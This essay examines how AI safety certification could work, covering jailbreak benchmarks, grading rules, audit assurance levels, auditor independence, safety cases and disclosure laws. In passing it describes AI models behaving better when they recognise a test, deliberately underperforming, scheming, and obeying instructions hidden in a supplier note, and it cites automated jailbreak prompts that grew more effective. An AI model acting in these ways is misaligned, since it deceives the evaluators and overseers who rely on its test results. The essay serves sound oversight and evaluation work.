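The percentages come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They imply a reference score of about 15.4%. On that scale, a system could have its answers to more than one in five prompts marked as violations and still get a "Good", although some of those violations are probably false alarms.

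Relative cut-offs help buyers choose among the products on sale, and they get stricter as the technology improves. They are less suitable for certification. If the reference score fell from 15% to 5%, a system with 10% violations would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. Relative cut-offs also can't show that a hazard is under control. A model that gives out weapons advice about as often as the best small free models would be rated "Good" on that hazard, however often that is. For severe harms, a standards body needs fixed limits, like those used for safety integrity levels.

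The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, and no system met it in the first AILuminate safety test or the draft jailbreak test. False alarms may be part of the reason, because even a perfect system will usually miss the top grade if the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of safe answers.

*AILuminate* is only partly right to argue that false alarms do much less damage to the other grades because they also inflate the reference score. Suppose a system's true rate of unsafe answers is 2% and the reference's is 6%. The ratio is one third, which earns a "Very Good". If the judges also flag 5% of safe answers, the measured rates become 6.9% and 10.7%, the ratio rises to 0.64, and the system gets only a "Good".

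The first English results covered models from 2024. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b "Very Good". In French, MLCommons rated Gemma only "Good". The French results also name systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but are missing from the results table, because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. Outsiders can't tell whether those systems did badly, and a certification scheme that let developers withdraw after seeing their grades would mostly publish good grades.

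Grades fall when testers use jailbreaks. In the draft test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, and six of them fell by two grades. The latest results, from October, cover eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks.

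Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues say these models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. A certifier should publish separate grades for ordinary use and for use under attack, and check that the model still answers harmless requests written in the same odd style.

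### Combining several hazards

Buyers want one grade, and the rule for combining hazards can change it a great deal. Suppose a chatbot gets these scores out of 100, where higher is safer:

| Hazard | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 96 | 10% |
| Self-harm | 94 | 20% |
| Privacy | 92 | 15% |
| Fraud | 90 | 15% |
| Biological weapons | 48 | 40% |

In this example, a score of 90 or more is an A, 80 to 89 a B, 70 to 79 a C, 60 to 69 a D and anything lower an E. The plain average is 84, a B. The weighted average is 74.9, a C. Under a weakest-link rule, the grade depends only on the lowest score, 48, so the chatbot gets an E.

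An average can hide a bad result on a rare hazard behind good results on common ones. AILuminate's overall grade has this problem because it pools all the answers. If each hazard had the same number of prompts, a system that gave violating answers to 90% of the weapons prompts and to no others would score 7.5% overall, which is "Very Good" on the scale above. A careful reader would find the problem in the separate grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard, but the system would still qualify under a purchasing rule that required only an overall "Very Good".

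Weighting test results helps, but someone has to choose the weights. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, they multiplied a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm by a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, which gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries. The same calculation gives about 7 per 100,000 for hate and toxicity. This is a sensible way to weight everyday harms, but it would give biological weapons a weight close to zero because hardly anyone asks about them, so the weights must also reflect severity.

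The weakest-link rule avoids disputes over how to weight hazards, but one wrong failure can lower the whole grade. Suppose a system deserves to pass on every hazard, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The chance of at least one wrong failure is 23% with five hazards and 46% with AILuminate's 12. A certifier can reduce this chance by repeating a failed test with new prompts, provided it sets the number of repeats in advance. A reasonable compromise is to require a pass on each severe hazard and average the results for the milder ones.

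### A weakest-link scheme in practice

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, applied the weakest-link rule to the way an organisation builds and runs an AI system, as well as to the results. Their assessors interview people involved with the system, from executives to end-users and those it affects, and collect code, data and documents. They then rate 41 items, such as data collection and monitoring, from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), for both process and outcomes. The items belong to five stages of the system's life, and each stage gets a rating:

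| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to evaluate | Assessors cannot rate at least one item |
| 2 | Below baseline industry expectations | At least one item is a 1 |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest item is a 2 |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every item is a 3 or 4 |

The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating, so one lagging item out of 41 keeps a system at 2 or below. The items also count equally, so a team that never documented its testing gets the same rating as one that has no way to switch off a harmful model.

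Rating 1 describes the assessors' access rather than the system, so it belongs with the assurance level. A developer that failed one stage and withheld the records for another would get an overall rating of 1, which would hide the known failure.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already retired, and seven about a system for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

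The pilots found that managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of the two projects had not properly consulted its intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

Most of the experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn. Three worried about errors, including assessors reaching inconsistent judgments. One thought the framework was less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

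Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots barely tested the half of the ratings that covers outcomes. In a real assessment, the missing information would mean a rating of 1. The study is decent evidence that structured interviews uncover problems, but nobody has yet shown that systems rated 4 cause less harm than systems rated 2, or that two teams would give the same system the same rating.

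### How much a clean result proves

The 3/*n* limit on a system's failure rate after *n* clean trials assumes that the trials are independent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996.

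So 3,000 clean trials support only the claim "under 0.1%", and a model that fails once in 1,500 attempts would still pass them all about one time in seven. Each failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Upper limit from 3,000 trials (95% confidence) | Trials needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

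On these figures, passing all of AILuminate's roughly 1,000 prompts for one hazard shows a failure rate below 0.3%, which is not enough to establish the 0.1% that "Excellent" requires. The October jailbreak test used 24 base prompts per hazard, so a system that passed all 24 could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to about 12%.

A certifier should base the grade on the upper confidence limit for a system's violation rate, not on the measured rate. AILuminate's "Excellent" grade allows 12 violations over the full 12,000 prompts, but a system could have no more than six to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%. *AILuminate* acknowledges that a system's error band can span several grades, mostly because of mistakes by the AI judges, and more prompts would not fix those mistakes. When the uncertainty comes from having too few prompts, grading by the upper limit gives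 a developer a reason to pay for a bigger test.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 100 ideas, each written in 30 ways. If the correlation between results within each group is *r*, the test is equivalent to roughly 3,000/(1 + 29*r*) independent trials. With *r* at 0.5, that is about 194 trials, and a test with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is under about 1.5%.

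Determined attackers violate the assumption more severely because they learn from each refusal and reuse any wording that works. *AILuminate* describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement.

Testing with fixed prompts, however many, cannot rule out that a determined person will find a way to bypass a system's safeguards. For this kind of misuse, a certifier should report the effort behind the result, for example that six specialists spent 300 hours and found no reliable way to bypass the safeguards. A purchaser can compare that with the effort a real attacker might make.

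### Keeping the test data from developers

A model can also score well because it saw the test questions during training. NIST designed its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to prevent this. Under the plan that NIST (2026) published in July, outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It launched with three tests and results from a single example model, which NIST's *AITE Overview* and NIST's *AITE Test Results* describe:

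| Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify measurements of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Check whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Spot public safety emergencies in video frames | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

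Random guessing on the genetics task would give an average error rate of 0.5, so the example model did worse than guessing, and the narrow interval makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. On the video task, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom, so a second model that scored 0.09 might be no worse than the example model.

The video task also shows how a scoring formula can include a judgment about harm. Its formula weights two error rates, false alarms and missed emergencies, and the weights set how many false alarms count as much as one missed emergency. A city that sends a fire engine to every alert would want different weights from one where a person checks the pictures first.

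NIST publishes scores without grades or cut-offs, and none of the three tasks measures a dangerous ability. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results are not endorsements and should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. But a certification scheme would need a closed environment and published uncertainty, and NIST's platform has both. NIST could add hazard tests to it if developers agreed to submit their models or a law required them to.

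### Whether a grade predicts ordinary use

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on a single try. People who use a model for the same job every day also need to know how often it fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests this with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Models from several developers get that question wrong. To pass, a model must correctly answer every repeat of a question and close variants of it.

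This stricter rule penalises inconsistent errors. Suppose a model gets 98% of questions right on a single try, and the test asks each question five times and requires all five answers to be right. If the model always fails the same questions, it still scores 98%. If its errors fall at random, it scores only about 90%. With a pass mark of 95%, the model with random errors would pass on single tries but fail under the stricter rule.

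Models also differ in how consistently they answer harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran 161 questions about scientific images three times each. The models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the 161 correctly all three times.

A grade should treat repeated tests differently for safeguards and for dangerous abilities. A model should pass a refusal test only if it refuses every repeat and rewording of the request, since an attacker needs just one answer. To test whether a model can design a pathogen, testers should count its best attempt out of many, because someone who wants the design can keep trying and discard the failures. Using single-try averages for both would overstate the safeguards and understate the danger.

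Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that this had become more common. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a better grade than it deserves, and more prompts of the same kind won't correct the error. Certifiers can make tests look more like real use and check the result against a sample of real conversations after release. If the model fails much more often with real users on comparable requests, the certifier should lower the grade while it finds out why.

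## Stating how thoroughly a system was checked

Two chatbots can earn the same grade on different evidence. One evaluator might spend three weeks sending prompts to a chatbot, while another spends six months at a rival developer, reading its logs and interviewing its staff. Suppose one system in ten has a serious hidden fault, and neither check raises false alarms, but the short check misses 60% of such faults and the long one misses 10%. If a check finds nothing, the chance that the system still has such a fault is about 6% after the short check and 1% after the long one.

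The assurance level does not depend on the result. If a six-month audit finds that a model is dangerous, the model gets a high assurance level and a bad grade.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already distinguish between two depths of checking. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines both in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for checks on information other than past financial accounts. The definitions use "engagement risk", the risk that the checker reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. The 60% and 10% miss rates above are rough equivalents.

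For reasonable assurance, the checker reduces engagement risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as "the developer followed its release procedure". For limited assurance, the checker does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the developer broke the procedure. Someone who had barely looked could truthfully say this, so the IAASB also requires the work to raise users' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount.

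A checker who cannot get enough evidence for either kind of conclusion may have to decline to give one, or resign. AI certifiers also need to be able to decline or resign. Otherwise, a developer that withholds its logs could still receive a weak pass.

The IAASB sets no number for "acceptably low" and leaves it to professional judgment. Accountants can work this way because they share training, methods and a long record of cases. AI evaluators share much less of this, so a scheme for AI has to specify the work that each level requires.

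### Four levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded to promote independent audits. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
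|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, training logs, computing records, staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
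| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, chips and unannounced site visits | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attempts to get past the safeguards, and read the documents they receive. They can find glaring gaps in the paperwork and abilities that standard tests bring out. They would probably miss an ability that takes skilled prompting to reveal, a training run the company did not mention, or anything it deliberately hid. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares this level to the outside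 evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call this level of checking an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors verify much of what they would take on trust at AAL-1. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, switch off all safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedures. This work can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not problems outside the sample or a sophisticated fraud.

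AAL-2 probably falls short of what accountants mean by reasonable assurance. The IAASB counts intentional misstatements as well as mistakes, so an accountant giving reasonable assurance cannot assume that the company is truthful.

AAL-3 auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and check the company's computing records for undisclosed runs. Someone other than the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to catch most concealment, but say a very sceptical party still would not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

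AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a sceptic, so the auditors assume that the company has large resources and will use any opportunity to cheat. They take apart sample chips to look for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers who report unexplained computing, and have several independent teams verify the findings. The methods resemble arms control inspections, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need them to check an agreement on AI safety.

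The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if there was investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at that time.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. A deep audit of a public chatbot could miss a more capable model that staff use internally with fewer safeguards. Changes to a chatbot's tools or filters can make an accurate report misleading within days.

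There is good reason to audit the whole company, but doing so makes a single level hard to interpret. A team with complete access to one model for three weeks would fit none of the four levels. A certificate should therefore state the time, access and scope alongside the AAL number. Scope matters most to a buyer, who may need information about one product more than about the company's other research.

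### What older schemes put behind the number

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Evaluators do more checks at each level, and from EAL2 up they also judge whether the product could resist an attacker of a stated strength.

| Level | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
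|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against the specification; search for publicly known weaknesses | None specified |
| EAL2 | Basic design information and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller testing; controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | More precise design descriptions and better-structured code | Moderate |
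| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal design verification; independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

Evaluators check the product against a "security target", a document that lists the protections it should provide. A firewall with a narrow target could reach EAL4 while one with a much broader target reached only EAL2, and the second might protect its owner better. *Common Criteria and NIST Evaluation*, from the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance, blurs the difference between rigorous evaluation and strong security. It states that a higher EAL "represents a higher level of security" before explaining that the rigour refers to the evaluation.

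According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides from UT Austin, an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. The timings may be out of date, since *Common Criteria EAL4+*, an advertisement from the laboratory CCLab, offers EAL4 with additional requirements within four months.

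There was little evidence in the scheme's early years that the money bought more security. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the American evaluation body for having no metrics to show that evaluations improved products. The GAO followed up and found that the body was still not collecting effectiveness metrics in August 2010. An AI scheme should collect such metrics from its first certificate. If serious faults turned up after release as often in systems checked at AAL-2 as in similar systems checked at AAL-1, buyers would have reason to doubt the more expensive level.

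Singapore has a cheaper scheme for internet-connected home devices such as cameras and routers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out four levels. The fees below, in Singapore dollars, come from the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* and cover the application but not the laboratory's work.

| Level | What the manufacturer must do | How the laboratory checks | Fee |
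|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid universal default passwords, keep software updated and handle reports of flaws | Reviews the manufacturer's declaration and evidence | $57 |
| 2 | Meet every mandatory requirement of a European standard for such devices | Reviews the declaration and evidence | $142 |
| 3 | Also build security into the development process | Scans the software, in about 3 to 5 working days | $633 |
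| 4 | Meet the Level 3 requirements | Also attacks the device, in up to 15 working days | $2,347 |

Since April 2025, manufacturers applying for the two lower levels have needed a laboratory's review, but laboratories still do not test the device at those levels. At Level 4, laboratories must spend at least four days on attacks they devise themselves. The agency says a device that passes should resist a basic attacker, but does not claim that it can resist every attack.

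Singapore's rating combines how much is required of a device with how thoroughly it was checked, which an AI certificate should state separately. Level 2 requires more of the device than Level 1 with the same depth of checking, while Level 4 mostly adds deeper checking. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers* describes a Level 2 product as one that "has met all mandatory security requirements of international standards". It does not mention there that the label is based on the manufacturer's own declaration, so a reasonable shopper would think that somebody had tested the product.

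Most labels may rest on such declarations. A chart presented at a meeting of the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2023) appears to put 82% of applications at Level 1. Declarations could be sensible for cheap light bulbs, where banning shared passwords removes a common weakness at little cost, but they would be a poor basis for certifying a model that might help with a biological weapon.

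### How independent the checker was

Under both schemes, a laboratory is either approved or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence is a matter of degree, especially now that auditors use AI agents to check other AI agents. Their protocol scores an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Score | P, principal: who controls the auditor | S, substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | E, evidence: who could alter the records unnoticed |
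|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The audited system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The provider or operator, who controls the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before logging them |
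| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component | Only someone who has broken the secure hardware that produced them |

In one example, an AI agent compares a company's invoices with its purchase orders and flags mismatches. The company's internal audit team rechecks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The team belongs to the same organisation, so P is 1. The agents share a model family and tools, so S is 0. The operator can rewrite the logs, so E is 1. The audit scores (1, 0, 1), and its overall grade is 0, the lowest of the three.

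The score is low because the second agent would probably miss some faults. If a supplier hides an instruction in a note and the first agent obeys it, a second agent from the same model family may well obey it too. An outside firm could do better by using another vendor's model, fixed rules for matching invoices, and records from secure hardware. Ghanem and Al-Bander score that audit (2, 3, 3), with an overall grade of 2.

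Adding auditors that make the same mistakes helps little, just as rewording one test prompt 30 times adds little to a test. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. The formula used for reworded prompts gives a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Any benchmark that relies on a panel of AI judges, including AILuminate, could have the same problem.

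In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, the internal audit catches and reports 5.9% of the missed faults in two of four fault classes and none in the other two. The outside audit catches at least 77.3% in every class, but only 45.8% under a less favourable assumption about how its AI checker's errors overlap with the agent's. The researchers chose the model's inputs, so these figures are not measured detection rates. The zeros are more robust because they follow from the assumption that faults in the latter two classes leave no trace in logs the operator can rewrite.

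The overall grade can also mislead. In the model, an outside audit scoring (2, 2, 2) gets a higher grade than an internal audit scoring (1, 3, 3), even though the outside audit catches at least 45.8% of faults in every class and the internal audit catches at least 51.6%. Certifiers should therefore publish all three scores. Even perfect scores don't show whether the auditor asked the right questions, and a tamper-proof log may be incomplete.

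### How confident the conclusion is

At AAL-2 and above, auditors also examine the developer's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assurance level describes how thoroughly the argument was checked, not how likely its conclusion is to be true. A long audit may just uncover more reasons to doubt it.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate the likelihood that part of a safety argument was correct. The argument was that a model could not add much to the danger of cyberattacks, and this part of it had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%. An argument with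 50 components would need 99.9% confidence in each for the same 95% overall.

This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them is wrong. Separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence in it. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to succeed, the chance that both fail is 1%. But arguments about AI often share an assumption, such as that the model performed at its full ability in the tests, and they may all fail if that assumption is wrong.

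Barrett and colleagues estimated the component probabilities by having language models play a panel of experts. Others can rerun this procedure more easily than they can reconvene a human panel, but the models may repeat the same mistake.

Confidence also depends on how much the developer claims. A developer might be 60% confident that its model poses no cyber risk, but 90% confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1% a year. A certificate that gives "90% confidence" is close to useless unless it includes the exact claim.

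A precise percentage can hide weak reasoning. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on recording doubts about safety cases, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to give an illusion of rigour. It recommends writing down the reasons for each doubt, particularly when someone dismisses it, so reviewers can check the decision.

Developers don't always state how much confidence their claims need. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no such analysis in Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme. It recommends that reviewers ask the developer for a confidence estimate, or at least for the parts of the argument the developer considers weakest. Ideally, the reviewers would first identify the weakest parts themselves. For now, such a list is probably more useful than a percentage, because an auditor can investigate each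 weak point.

Some arguments are also much harder to check for completeness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contrasts a scheming coding agent with a future superintelligence. People can more easily list the ways a coding agent might cause harm, and can plausibly block them. For a system that does not exist yet, an auditor might verify every step of the argument and still miss a route to disaster that nobody had thought of.

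### Levels that nobody can reach yet

A fair objection to the AAL scale is that half of it describes audits nobody can perform. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that cryptographic proof of what a frontier model computed is not ready for routine use, and that there are hardly any auditors who would score 3 on P.

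An empty top level does little harm by itself. Common Criteria includes EAL7 even though its practical use is limited to products with narrow security functions that suit extensive mathematical analysis. The standard also describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for existing product lines, because higher levels generally require developers to plan for evaluation from the start. AI developers face a similar problem because they cannot create trustworthy training records for a model they have already trained, though they can start keeping tamper-evident records now.

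If a law required AAL-3 before anyone could provide it, developers would need the certificate to sell their models, and auditors would be under pressure to relabel AAL-2 work as AAL-3. A better rule would set the assurance level that each risk category needs and require the certifier to state any shortfall. The buyer of a hiring tool could then decide whether a less thorough check was good enough, but a public authority should make that decision for a model that might help kill thousands of people, because the people at risk are not the ones buying the model.

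## How mandatory disclosure supplies evidence for certification

Evaluators at every assurance level start from the developer's account of its system. A law can require developers to provide that account and can punish false statements in it. But a written claim is weak evidence until someone checks it against logs, repeated tests or interviews.

### Turning a sentence into a test

The safety framework of the AI developer xAI includes a promise to "regularly review our adherence with this RMF", its risk management framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies, gave xAI 10% for internal audit because the promise does not involve an independent audit. An evaluator could hardly fail xAI on this sentence, since even one review every five years is arguably regular. A standards body could tighten it like this:

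| Part | Version a certifier could use |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Every six months, staff who do not run the safety work compare each commitment with what the company did, and record every breach |
| Test | The evaluator traces commitments through the company's records and compares the findings with the latest review |
| Evidence | The last two reviews, with dates and authors, plus the relevant logs, test results and approvals |
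| Pass | Both reviews were on time, and the latest recorded every breach the evaluator found |
| Fail | A review was late or missing, or left out a breach |

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts 48 commitments in the December 2025 version of xAI's framework. If a review had overlooked breaches of five commitments, an evaluator who checked ten of the 48 at random would miss all five about 29% of the time. With only 48, the evaluator might as well check them all. A company could also admit to a dozen breaches and still pass, because this test covers only the quality of the reviews. The standard needs a separate requirement that companies keep their commitments.

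A certification standard should specify a test's format as well as its pass mark, because the format can change how models compare. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. OpenAI had disclosed this format, and SecureBio, which developed the test, had not yet published its recommended one. SecureBio later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. An evaluator who repeated OpenAI's version could have confirmed the 59% and wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

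### What developers must disclose, to whom and when

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's.

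Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, they submit a detailed Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

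| Item | SB 53 | RAISE | EU Code | Can an evaluator use it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; changes within 30 days | Same, but "in detail" | AI Office, within 5 business days | No, it needs tests |
| Model's intended uses | Public, by release | Same | AI Office, by release | Yes, to define what the certificate covers |
| Risk assessments | Public summary, by release | Same | AI Office: results, methods and at least five random samples per test | EU version mostly; American summaries no |
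| Outside evaluators | Public statement of how far they were involved | Same | AI Office: their available reports, or reasons for using none | The reports, yes |
| What would undermine the safety argument | Not required | Not required | AI Office, by release | Yes, as triggers for a new check |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | Summary to a financial services office, usually every three months | Covered in the Model Report | Summaries no |
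| Serious incidents | Emergency Services, within 15 days | Financial services office, within 72 hours | AI Office, first report within 2 to 15 days | Yes, as triggers |

Both American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They require the safety framework and the risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that compute threshold, so neither law appears to require a transparency report for them.

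New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, which would give an evaluator almost no evidence about safety. However, the state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for test evidence closer to what the AI Office receives.

All these regimes allow developers to hand over most of the information on release day. The EU Code allows another 15 business days for the full Model Report if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim one. Both deadlines are too late for a certifier who has to decide before release, since even the lightest AAL audit takes weeks, so a certification law would need an earlier one.

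### Who sees what

A developer might claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons. A public summary could give the test results and name the outside testers. A fuller file for the regulator could add the number of failures, the test method and sample answers. An evaluator working on site could read every attempt to get past the safeguards, including the successful ones, and try new ones.

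The EU Code's strongest disclosure requirements cover what the regulator receives. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. It can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the developer must keep for ten years. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

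California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose more to the public but less to the regulator. The state receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, but does not routinely receive unredacted versions of what developers publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that the summaries cover an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance to make them more useful. It also warns that developers could treat such a list as the most they need to disclose.

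Neither state law gives outside evaluators a right to inspect on site, although the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would give licensed auditors access to company materials. Some claims are nearly impossible to check without such access. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can learn by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data. A model may also have memorised a book without repeating it. Even an evaluator who sees the training data can more easily confirm that the developer used the listed sources than that the list is complete.

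Businesses that build on a model need different information again. The form in the EU Code's transparency chapter marks whether each item is for these businesses or for the authorities (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). The businesses can ask for more if they need it to integrate the model or comply with the law, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer.

### What redaction costs a reader

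Both state laws let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose one developer reports that its safeguards failed 12 times in 4,000 attacks. A rival says only that its failure rate was "within our internal limit" and redacts the figures, citing public safety. A reader can't tell which system is safer, or whether the rival withheld the figures because they were dangerous to publish or because they were embarrassing. If developers with bad results redact more, the published figures will also make the industry look safer than it is.

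A standards body could list figures that developers may not redact, such as the numbers of jailbreak attempts and failures. These figures would help attackers little, unlike the wording of a successful jailbreak, which they could use. If a detail has to stay secret, a third party who has seen it can attest to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives developers credit for sensitive details they withhold if a third party attests to them.

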